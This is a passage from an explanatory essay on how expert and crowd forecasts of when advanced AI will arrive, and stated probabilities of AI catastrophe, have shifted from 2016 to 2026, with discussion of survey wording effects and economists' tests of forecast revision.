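Carlsmith also warns against reading too much into very small numbers. He imagines someone demanding to know the probability that the next US president will be a potato. The other person says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰ when the questioner scoffs. The questioner accuses her of incoherence, because she has raised her estimate ten-billion-fold, and a coherent person would have given such an increase at most one chance in ten billion.

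The arithmetic is correct, but the accusation is silly. She picked the first number to end the conversation and hadn't formed any expectations about what she might think a moment later, so it makes no sense to hold her to any.

Carlsmith thinks probabilities of AI catastrophe deserve more serious debate than this, but that the same caution applies to a sceptic who once said one in five million. Suppose she sees something alarming and now thinks 20 percent is about right. Her estimate has risen a million-fold, and she might be tempted to give a lower number so her old self doesn't look foolish. Carlsmith advises her to admit that the old number was wrong and say 20 percent. She should still check whether her earlier self knew something she has since forgotten.

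This defense is weaker for numbers that people worked out carefully. Carlsmith's 5 percent came from a long report that assigned a probability to each step of an argument. He says he was simply wrong, rather than excusing the number as an offhand remark.

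## How have forecasts of AI's arrival moved since 2016?

The longest record of opinion about AI's arrival is AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The survey's questions have hardly changed since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts asks some researchers when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when they expect "full automation of labor", meaning that, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

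AI researchers surveyed in 2016 collectively gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2061. In the 2022 survey, which 738 researchers answered, that date was 2059, or 2060 in a later analysis. In the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 answered, it was 2047. The date thus moved one or two years earlier over the first six years, and another 12 or 13 years earlier over the next fourteen months.

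The date for full automation of labor moved more than the date for high-level machine intelligence, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts summed up the two changes as a drop of one to five decades. But both forecast waits shrank by a little over a third, from 38 years to 24 for high-level machine intelligence and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the two surveys. In the second survey, the researchers also forecast earlier dates for particular skills. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code by about 2027. In 2023 they expected it by 2025, though 80,000 Hours points out that AI could perhaps already do it when they were surveyed.

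More than 1,000 researchers took the next survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026. Solving such a problem is a different milestone from high-level machine intelligence, so this answer doesn't show whether the researchers' overall dates moved again after 2023.

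### How much the wording matters

The 2047 date comes from an average of fitted curves and isn't the typical researcher's answer. AI Impacts asked half the respondents in what year the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and asked the other half how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves' probabilities for each year, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

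Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyses the raw answers from 2023. Respondents who were asked when the chance would reach 50 percent gave a median answer of 20 years away, or 2043. Those who were asked for the probability by a given year gave a median of 30 percent for 20 years away, and the median didn't reach 50 percent until 40 years away, or 2063. AI Impacts assigned the two forms at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The 20-year gap between them comes from the form of the question, and it is larger than the 13-year jump between the surveys.

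The gap between tasks and occupations also comes from wording, since AI Impacts assigned those questions at random too. In a third comparison, the median researcher gave a 10 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2043, as 80,000 Hours notes, but the median chance given for machines that could do every task by then was 30 percent among people asked to name a probability. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the second figure should not be higher than the first.

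The date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. They can't just average the years that people named, because a few respondents wrote enormous numbers. The mean answer for a 50 percent chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Adamczewski merges the questions about tasks and occupations and, for each year, uses the median researcher's probability instead of the average. This moves the 50 percent date from 2047 to 2073. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and he would rather not publish a single date. He suggests reporting that the median researcher thinks full automation is 20 percent likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80 percent likely by 2103. That summary still leaves out a lot of disagreement, since a quarter of the researchers gave it less than a 1 percent chance by 2048 and another quarter gave it more than 60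 percent.

These problems make the surveys a poor guide to when researchers expect advanced AI. The surveys are better for tracking how opinion has changed, because AI Impacts asked nearly the same questions, in both forms, each time. If a quirk of wording adds ten years to the forecast in every survey, the difference between two surveys stays the same.

A change in who answers the survey could affect the combined date. In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 authors from six publication venues, and about 15 percent of them took part. If authors from the four new venues expected AI sooner than the others did, the combined date would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. AI Impacts found that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the rest, and that they were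 84 percent as likely to respond as the average person contacted.

Still, most of the jump probably reflects a real change in opinion. The predicted dates for particular skills also moved earlier, as did the predictions of forecasters outside the survey at about the same time. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, predicted that AGI would arrive considerably earlier than it had predicted in 2022.

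### Metaculus and its changing crowd

Metaculus forecasters moved further than the researchers did. In 2020 their community forecast put AGI 50 years away, at about 2070. By early 2025 the median was 2031. By February 2026 it had moved later, to 2033, and the forecasters gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2029.

The Metaculus question uses its own definition of AGI, which has four conditions, and the forecast combines the views of nearly 2,000 people. 80,000 Hours thinks the definition is too strict because it requires skill with robots, which an AI wouldn't need for most office work. It also thinks the definition is too loose because it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs. The Metaculus forecasters and the researchers answered different questions, so their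 dates of 2033 and 2047 aren't directly comparable.

The Metaculus crowd also changes, since anyone can join it. Suppose 60 forecasters expect AGI in 2060 and 40 expect it in 2035, so the median is 2060. If 50 newcomers who all expect 2035 then join, 90 of the 150 forecasters expect 2035, and the median drops by 25 years without anyone changing their mind. Metaculus seems to attract people unusually interested in AI, and it is hard to tell from the median alone how much of its fall came from newcomers.

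Different groups give very different answers to the same question. In 2022, 33 superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political events, used the Metaculus definition and gave AGI a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2048. Samotsvety used the same definition in 2023 and gave about a 28 percent chance by 2030. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, so timing may explain part of the difference, but Samotsvety's members also follow AI much more closely. The research group Epoch AI describes another group, many of them in their first five years of working on AI. Half the group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years before the date in the AI Impacts survey.

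### Two people who kept changing their dates

Following the same people over time avoids this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland, one of the leaders of Samotsvety, are both members of the AI Futures Project. They have published more dated forecasts than almost anyone else, and Lifland has collected them for the AI Futures Project. These are their median dates for AGI:

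| When they gave it | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 (inferred) | no record |
| Early 2020 | 2050 (inferred) | no record |
| November 2020 | 2030 ("point of no return") | no record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 (transformative AI) |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
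| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo never stated the first two medians. In 2018 he gave a 30 percent chance on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40 percent for a similar milestone. Lifland guessed from these answers that Kokotajlo's medians might have been about 2070 and 2050. A rise of ten percentage points on a question with a fixed date therefore appears in the table as a median twenty years earlier. When a distribution has a long right tail, a small change in probability can shift the median by many years.

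Kokotajlo's figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", after which it would be too late to change how AI turns out. That could come before AGI, so the change of milestone may explain part of the apparent fall from 2050 to 2030. It can't explain much of it, because he later said that by August 2021 his median for AI itself was 2029. He had therefore moved nearly all the way to his earlier dates more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He then stayed at 2027 for about two years while other people's forecasts moved earlier.

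Lifland changed his forecast more gradually. In 2021 he gave "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, somewhat more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50 percent chance by 2060. At the time he discounted the views of people who worked on AI, because he thought the field attracted people who expected transformative AI soon. By July 2022 AI had done much better than he expected on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, and he raised his probability for 2036 to about 20 percent. He revised his forecast three more times, reaching a median of 2032, and then moved the median to 2031 in April 2025.

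His answers can also be compared as probabilities for a fixed date. His mid-2024 median of 2035 implies about a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2036, up from a little over 10 percent three years earlier. The earlier figure was for transformative AI rather than AGI, but that difference is unlikely to explain a rise of this size.

### The reversal of 2025

In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He gave several reasons, chiefly an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the size of the gap between an AI that had mastered the standard tests and one that could do the real work. He said he had probably found it convincing because AI companies seemed to be getting less out of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. By November he said that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario and that he expected AGI around 2030.

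In July 2025, Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 because he had corrected errors in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and because there were signs that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035 after seeing early results from the project's next model. His reversal therefore came partly from changes to the forecasting models and only partly from news about AI.

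This reversal was real, though some newspapers exaggerated it by comparing a most likely year with a median. Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about three and a half years, and Lifland's moved later by about the same amount in nine months.

Some of this shift would have happened simply because time passed without AI arriving. If the hazard rate is constant and known, the median forecast moves one year later with each such year. That could account for half of the two-year move on Metaculus, but less than a third of Kokotajlo's or Lifland's. The effect would be somewhat larger if the forecasters were unsure of the hazard rate, and smaller if they thought it was rising.

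Other forecasters turned around at the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts the medians of 13 people, along with those of Metaculus and of FutureSearch itself, a company that makes AI forecasting tools. It includes only people who have published at least two precise forecasts for roughly the same milestone, which is that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The chart shows three periods:

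- Between 2023 and early 2025, most of them moved to earlier dates.
- During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford all moved later. Only Todd moved earlier.
- Between January and April 2026, everyone who published a new date moved earlier.

The chart is better evidence of which way forecasts moved than of how far. FutureSearch admits that its definition fits some of these people's forecasts only loosely, and it rounds all the forecasts to four points in time, so a change from January 2026 can appear under late 2025. People who saw no reason to change their date may not have published a new one, in which case "everyone who updated" leaves them out. But changes in who was included can't explain the pattern, since the chart compares each person's forecast with their own earlier one.

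### The return to earlier dates

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026. The first two revisions give medians for the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's software engineers. The third concentrates on the Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace the best human researchers:

| Forecast date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
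| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The April revision rested mainly on METR's "time horizon", which is the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, both forecasters had thought that this length was doubling every 5.5 months. After METR improved its method and tested new models, Kokotajlo changed his estimate to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought that an Automated Coder would need an 80 percent success rate on tasks that take a person three years, but the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded him that one year would be enough. Both forecasters also moved their medians for AGI about a year and a half earlier,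 which would put Kokotajlo's around mid-2029 and Lifland's around mid-2033.

In August, Lifland and colleagues added a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. In the simplest version of the method, the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at five months per doubling, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's own staff suggested a doubling time closer to 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would distort the doubling time only if the overestimate had been growing. Kokotajlo settled on five months because he partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt,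 who both thought the doubling was slower.

A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date, and the forecasters said their forecasts had changed slightly overall. But Kokotajlo's published median moved by more than half a year, perhaps partly because it now explicitly assumes no slowdown.

The change in November was much larger, especially for Lifland. An AI that can replace the best human researchers can presumably also replace software engineers. If he thinks AI will probably be able to replace those researchers by the end of 2027, his median for replacing software engineers can't be later than that. That median was January 2030 in August, so it must have moved at least two years earlier in less than three months.

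Much of this change depends on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that perhaps 80 percent of the increase was due to AI itself. But it also said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and progress at 1.3 times would be much less remarkable. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusion. They also extended the trend in how much faster AI company staff say they work, which gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in mid-2028. Extending the trend in how many of Anthropic's research tasks AI can do gives late 2027. When they kept only the runs of their own model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The earliest dates therefore depend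 entirely on METR, but a date around the end of 2027 does not.

The forecasters' comparisons with their own scenario changed in the same direction. In April they thought events were moving about 65 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, and in August 70 to 90 percent as fast. By November they calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later.

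They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AGI, which they define as AI able to do all white-collar work better than top experts, would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo's forecast may therefore be close to the 2027 median he held from late 2022 to early 2025. Lifland's forecast, at least for coding, is now earlier than it was in April 2025, when his date for AGI was at its earliest and his median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030.

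### Who still expects a longer wait?

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, two researchers who have long been sceptical of early dates, have forecasts at the late end of the FutureSearch chart, later than those of the Metaculus forecasters. Besiroglu's forecast moved later in 2023 and 2024, when most of the others were moving earlier. Some people with early medians also consider a long delay possible. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, who forecasts with Kokotajlo and Lifland, had a median of January 2029 for the Automated Coder but gave a 10 percent chance that it would not arrive before 2050.

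The people in the tracker don't represent everyone who works on AI, because FutureSearch chose them partly for their track records and most researchers have never published one precise date, let alone two. The AI Impacts surveys cover a much broader group, whose date in 2023 was still 2047. Some well-informed people changed their forecasts by decades, but the surveys suggest that researchers in general changed theirs by less.

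Even so, all of these series show a large net move to earlier dates. The researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence had moved 14 years earlier by 2023. By early 2026 the Metaculus date had moved about 37 years earlier, Lifland's 25 and Kokotajlo's, if his inferred starting point is right, almost 40. These last three figures include the reversal of 2025, which added between two and four years to each date. The reversal was small compared with the overall change, but large enough to mislead anyone who expected the trend to continue. By April 2025, Lifland had moved his median earlier five times in a row, but over the next year he added about four years to it before moving it earlier again.

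## How have stated probabilities of AI catastrophe moved?

AI researchers' estimates of the danger have changed much less than their forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", the same as in 2016. A year later the median was still 5 percent, although the researchers' forecast date for human-level AI was 13 years earlier than in 2022.

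AI Impacts tells the researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and asks how good or bad its effect on humanity will be "in the long run". They divide 100 percent among five outcomes, of which "extremely bad" is the worst. Many of them also answer a question about extinction, which AI Impacts picks at random from two or three versions. Grace and colleagues give the results for both years:

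| Outcome | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming human-level AI | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes the same | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024. Traders in *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a play-money prediction market on Manifold, gave a 69 percent chance that the survey's median probability of "extremely bad" outcomes would be above 5 percent.

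When people answer in round numbers, the median can stay the same even if many answers change. If 40 of 100 researchers say 1 percent, 20 say 5 percent and 40 say 10 percent, nine of those at 1 percent could move to 10 percent without changing the median. The share of researchers who put the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes at 10 percent or more is more sensitive to such changes. It fell from 48 percent to 38 percent, and the mean also fell. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect on opinion.

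Researchers' answers about extinction hardly changed, so the fall from 14 to 9 does not show that they became calmer. Only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022, so a real change of three or four points in its mean could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a similar fall.

The answers also contradict one another. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so the third row of the table should never be higher than the second, but it is in both years. Naming a cause seems to have made the disaster easier to imagine. In 2023, researchers also gave a higher average probability to extinction or something similarly severe than to "extremely bad" outcomes in general. Perhaps they gave less to the worst outcome because they had to divide 100 percent among five. Changing the wording affected the mean more than a year of news did.

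### Why earlier dates need not raise the number

Suppose a researcher thinks human-level AI has a 5 percent chance of being disastrous, and that any disaster would come as soon as the AI did. In 2022 she gives the AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2060, so her probability of a disaster by then is half of 5 percent, or 2.5 percent. In 2023 she raises the chance of arrival by 2060 to 65 percent, and her probability of a disaster by then rises to 3.25 percent. But AI Impacts asks her to assume that the AI will exist and sets no deadline, so she answers 5 percent both times.

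The extinction questions don't ask her to assume anything, but most of them have no deadline. If she is nearly sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually, expecting it 13 years sooner makes almost no difference to her answer. Even on the version with a 100-year limit, moving the date from 2060 to 2047 matters little, because both dates fall well within that limit.

A researcher's answer should rise if she thinks early arrival is more dangerous, for instance because people will have less time to prepare. The flat median suggests that most researchers didn't think this, or that they saw good news about safety that made up for it. They may also have been using 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", in which case only a great deal of news would change their answer.

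Estimates this small change easily. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. Those who had first seen the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers are less susceptible to this effect, though perhaps not immune.

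### The Persuasion Tournament

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various threats to humanity for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3 percent, and the median superforecaster said 0.38 percent. Excluding seven people who answered zero, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent.

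The participants spent four months trading arguments, with prizes for persuasive ones, and the two sides hardly moved closer together. The institute tried again in 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. During that project, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent.

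Someone who has already heard most of the arguments should expect another round to change their estimate little, so such small changes don't show that anyone was stubborn. But a superforecaster whose estimate is 0.38 percent can give at most a 4 percent chance that it will ever reach 10 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute has continued to ask experts about AI. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts predict outcomes such as losses from cybercrime and the number of authoritarian states. Those forecasts will be easier to check than a forecast of extinction, but they can't show whether the 3 percent has changed.

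### People who work on the problem

A survey before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, produced much higher figures. In February, 59 attendees estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

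The question didn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from dangers such as nuclear war after civilization collapses. Another put extinction below 10 percent but thought permanent disempowerment quite likely, and added that this might not make the future bad. The 25 percent is therefore a p(doom) only if AI accounts for nearly all of it.

The nearest earlier figure comes from *Existential risk from AI survey results* (2021), in which 44 people working on long-term AI risk estimated the probability that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what their makers intended. Their median was 30 percent and their mean was 40 percent. The 2021 question covers a broader outcome than the 2026 one and has no deadline, though it is limited to one cause. The 2026 median is five points lower, but the questions differ too much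 for a meaningful comparison.

Stated probabilities depend most on which group is surveyed. In the group of mostly junior AI professionals that Epoch AI describes, three-quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10 percent. In the AI Impacts survey, 38 percent of researchers gave a probability of 10 percent or more.

### Five people who changed their number, or didn't

Lists of individual estimates look like a richer source. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has one that runs from below 0.01 percent for Yann LeCun to 99.9 percent for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But a list gives each person one number, and a change needs two. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, appears at 20 percent, and without a second figure for the same outcome and deadline he can't be followed. These five people come closest to having given comparable numbers twice:

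| Person | Earlier estimate | Later estimate | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | 5%, catastrophe by 2070 (2021) | More than 10% (soon afterwards) | Up |
| Paul Christiano | 4%, loss of control within a year (September 2026) | "More like" 10% than 1%, takeover within a year (November 2026) | Probably up |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25%, no deadline (2023) | 25%, no deadline (2025) | Level or up |
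| Geoffrey Hinton | 10%, extinction within 20 years (2025 or before) | 10%, extinction (September 2026) | Level |
| David Dalrymple | Higher | 5% (July 2026) | Down |

Carlsmith's change came mostly from reconsidering his own figures. Of the other changes, Christiano's is the best documented. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that he "now" believed there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. In a footnote, he put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Ten weeks later, in an interview for *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk".

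The later one-year window ends about two months after the earlier one, which explains very little of the rise. In September he assigned 11 percentage points to the second and third years. If he spread them evenly, two extra months would add about one point, and his September estimate for the later window would have been about 5 percent. A coherent forecaster at 5 percent can expect to reach 10 percent with a probability of up to 50 percent, so the rise would not count against him.

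But his estimate may have risen by less than the headlines suggest. In terms of ratios, his September figure of 4 percent was already more like 10 percent than 1, since 10 is two and a half times 4, while 4 is four times 1. He also said that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10 percent if developers went ahead at full speed, which suggests that he did mean something near 10 percent, though he never said exactly that.

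According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month, and to METR's work on how fast Anthropic was progressing. Both are mainly evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, his estimate of more than 10 percent takeover risk without a slowdown implies he thinks superintelligence would have more than a 30 percent chance of taking over.

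His older estimates cover different outcomes or periods. The 46 percent beside his name in *The AI Risk Spectrum* is the unrounded version of his 2023 estimate of about 50 percent, which covers far more than an AI takeover. Comparing it with the 10 percent from November 2026 would make it look as if his fears had shrunk by three-quarters. In 2023 he also gave 22 percent to an AI takeover at any time. His 15 percent for three years is compatible with that estimate, so we can't tell whether he now thinks a takeover is more likely overall or just expects it sooner.

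Amodei's second figure, from an Axios event in September 2025, equals the top of his earlier range, and he described the outcome loosely both times. Dalrymple is the only one of the five whose number clearly fell. The title of The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026) gives his p(doom) as "down to 5%" but omits the earlier figure. He has given up on countries coordinating over the safe use of AI. He thinks the important question now is whether aligned AI systems can recognize shared notions of good and work together to defend them.

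### Hinton's two numbers

Hinton's public estimate has been steady, but it may not be the number he believes. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that if he were advising governments, he would give a 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. It also quotes him as saying in April 2024 that he actually thinks the risk is "more than 50%".

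Hinton has explained that the higher number is his own view and the lower one takes into account the views of people who are less worried. If he defers to them, the lower number is his credence, and the higher one is what he would believe if he ignored everyone else. But if he gives the lower number because it sounds reasonable to governments, his credence is above 50 percent and the public figure understates it. A chart that mixed the two kinds of answer would show his estimate moving between 10 and 50 percent, even if he had not changed his mind.

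### September 2026

A similar question applies to the estimates that AI company staff gave in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

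Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collects the replies. Within an hour and a half, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that Coxon was right and that his own estimate for the next decade was above 10 percent. Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called the worry common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said it had been his job to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but found the current pace terrifying.

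Later, Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a 70 percent chance of extinction within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* describes a video in which Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10 percent. In October, Turner gave a figure of one in three within ten years, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

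Most of these statements look like first disclosures rather than changes of mind. Hubinger, Wang and Turner all said that they or their colleagues already had this fear. Christiano, who published his 4 percent in the same week, is the exception, since he said his view was new and gave reasons for it. Irving falls in between. He told Reuters that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast", which is a claim about the world, and that people in the field had a duty to be direct, which is a reason to disclose a view one already holds.

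The figures themselves were not unusual either. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, between 41 and 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming because it covers only a decade, but other high estimates with deadlines were already public. A month before Coxon resigned, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a 35 to 40 percent chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026).

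Disclosures can raise the average published estimate without anyone becoming more worried. Suppose 50 researchers all privately think the risk is 15 percent. Twenty of them have told newspapers 5 percent, and the other 30 have said nothing. After a colleague resigns, those 30 publicly give their real figure. The average published estimate rises from 5 percent to 11 percent, though no credence has changed. This doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence, which applies only to credences.

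Coxon's claim that senior people soften their words is plausible, and Hinton's two numbers show how it could happen, but it rests on one man's report of private conversations. Some outsiders suspect instead that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Drake Thomas of Anthropic denied this, saying he would burn his shares in the company for a 1 percent better chance of survival. The replies can't show what the typical employee believes, because they came from people who agreed with Coxon, and a colleague who privately thought the risk was 1 percent had little reason to announce it that week.

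### Is there a general upward drift?

The data are too thin to show a predictable drift in these estimates. Only AI Impacts has asked similar people the same question in several years, and its median answer didn't change between 2016 and 2023. Among the five individuals, two estimates probably rose, one fell and two stayed about the same. One of the increases had little to do with news, and the other happened over ten weeks.

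Published estimates from different groups can easily be mistaken for an alarming trend. AI experts in the Persuasion Tournament said 3 percent in 2022, AI researchers said 5 percent in 2023, and the safety leaders said 25 percent in 2026, which looks like an eightfold rise in four years. The three groups would have disagreed in any year, and the safety leaders, who gave the highest estimate, had chosen careers in preventing such disasters.

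Estimates of risk over the next few years have probably risen. Anyone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous and comes to expect it sooner must raise her near-term estimate, even if she thinks the AI is no more dangerous than before. Suppose she thinks superintelligence has a 30 percent chance of leading to a takeover. If her probability that it arrives within a year rises from 5 percent to 33 percent, her estimate of the risk for that year rises from 1.5 percent to about 10 percent, while her long-run estimate may not change. Many forecasters now expect AI earlier than they did, so many of them should have made a similar revision, whether or not they published it.

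Researchers in general may also have become more worried since 2023. That year, AI Impacts asked them what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 percent chose something slower than the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions and samples differ, though, and a researcher could favor a slowdown while still putting the risk at 5 percent.

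## How can a forecasting error be told apart from ordinary learning?

A forecaster whose estimates keep rising may be reacting too slowly to news, or correctly to a series of developments that each justify a higher estimate. Economists have studied this problem for decades because professional forecasters of growth or oil prices often revise their forecasts in the same direction several times in a row. Their tests compare large numbers of revisions, and most also require data on the final outcome. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have been revised only a few times, and their outcome isn't known yet.

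### Does one revision predict the next?

A coherent forecaster's last revision shouldn't help anyone predict the average size of her next one. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested this by taking a series of forecasts of the same event and computing the correlation between each revision and the one before it. If each forecast already uses the information in the earlier ones, the correlation should be about zero. A positive correlation, or momentum, suggests that forecasters incorporate news gradually. Of Nordhaus's 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, 50 showed momentum.

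*Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters* (Nordhaus and Durlauf, 1984), an earlier study of about 1,200 revisions, suggested as a reason that the forecasters seemed to dislike large, sudden changes, perhaps because these look inconsistent.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, use a related test that also needs the outcome. It fits the equation

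outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast).

If b is 0.5, a forecaster who has just raised her forecast by 2 points is still 1 point too low on average, leaving aside any constant bias a. If b is negative, she has raised it too far. *Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) applied this test to professional forecasts of a short-term US interest rate and found a b of 0.62 for forecasts three quarters ahead. For the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth four years ahead, b was −1.63. Forecasters can therefore appear to revise too little on one question and too much on another.

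A group's average forecast can show momentum even if nobody in the group is slow to update. Suppose ten forecasters each read the same report in a different week and immediately move from 20 to 30 percent. The average rises by one point a week for ten weeks. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) found something similar in economic surveys, where individuals typically overreacted to news while the average forecast underreacted. Jeff Fuhrer also studied individual answers but found that individuals underreacted, so economists haven't settled whether individuals are slow to update. Forecasters who copy each other can also produce momentum.

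The post that quoted Scott Alexander's complaint about Metaculus also tested for momentum there, using the median forecasts that the site shows the public on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, probably because of noise. On a question with few forecasters, one odd answer can push the median from 40 percent to 42, and the next few answers bring it back. Questions with more forecasters reversed less, and the most popular ones showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1. The author estimated that by eye from a chart and wasn't fully convinced that the momentum was real.

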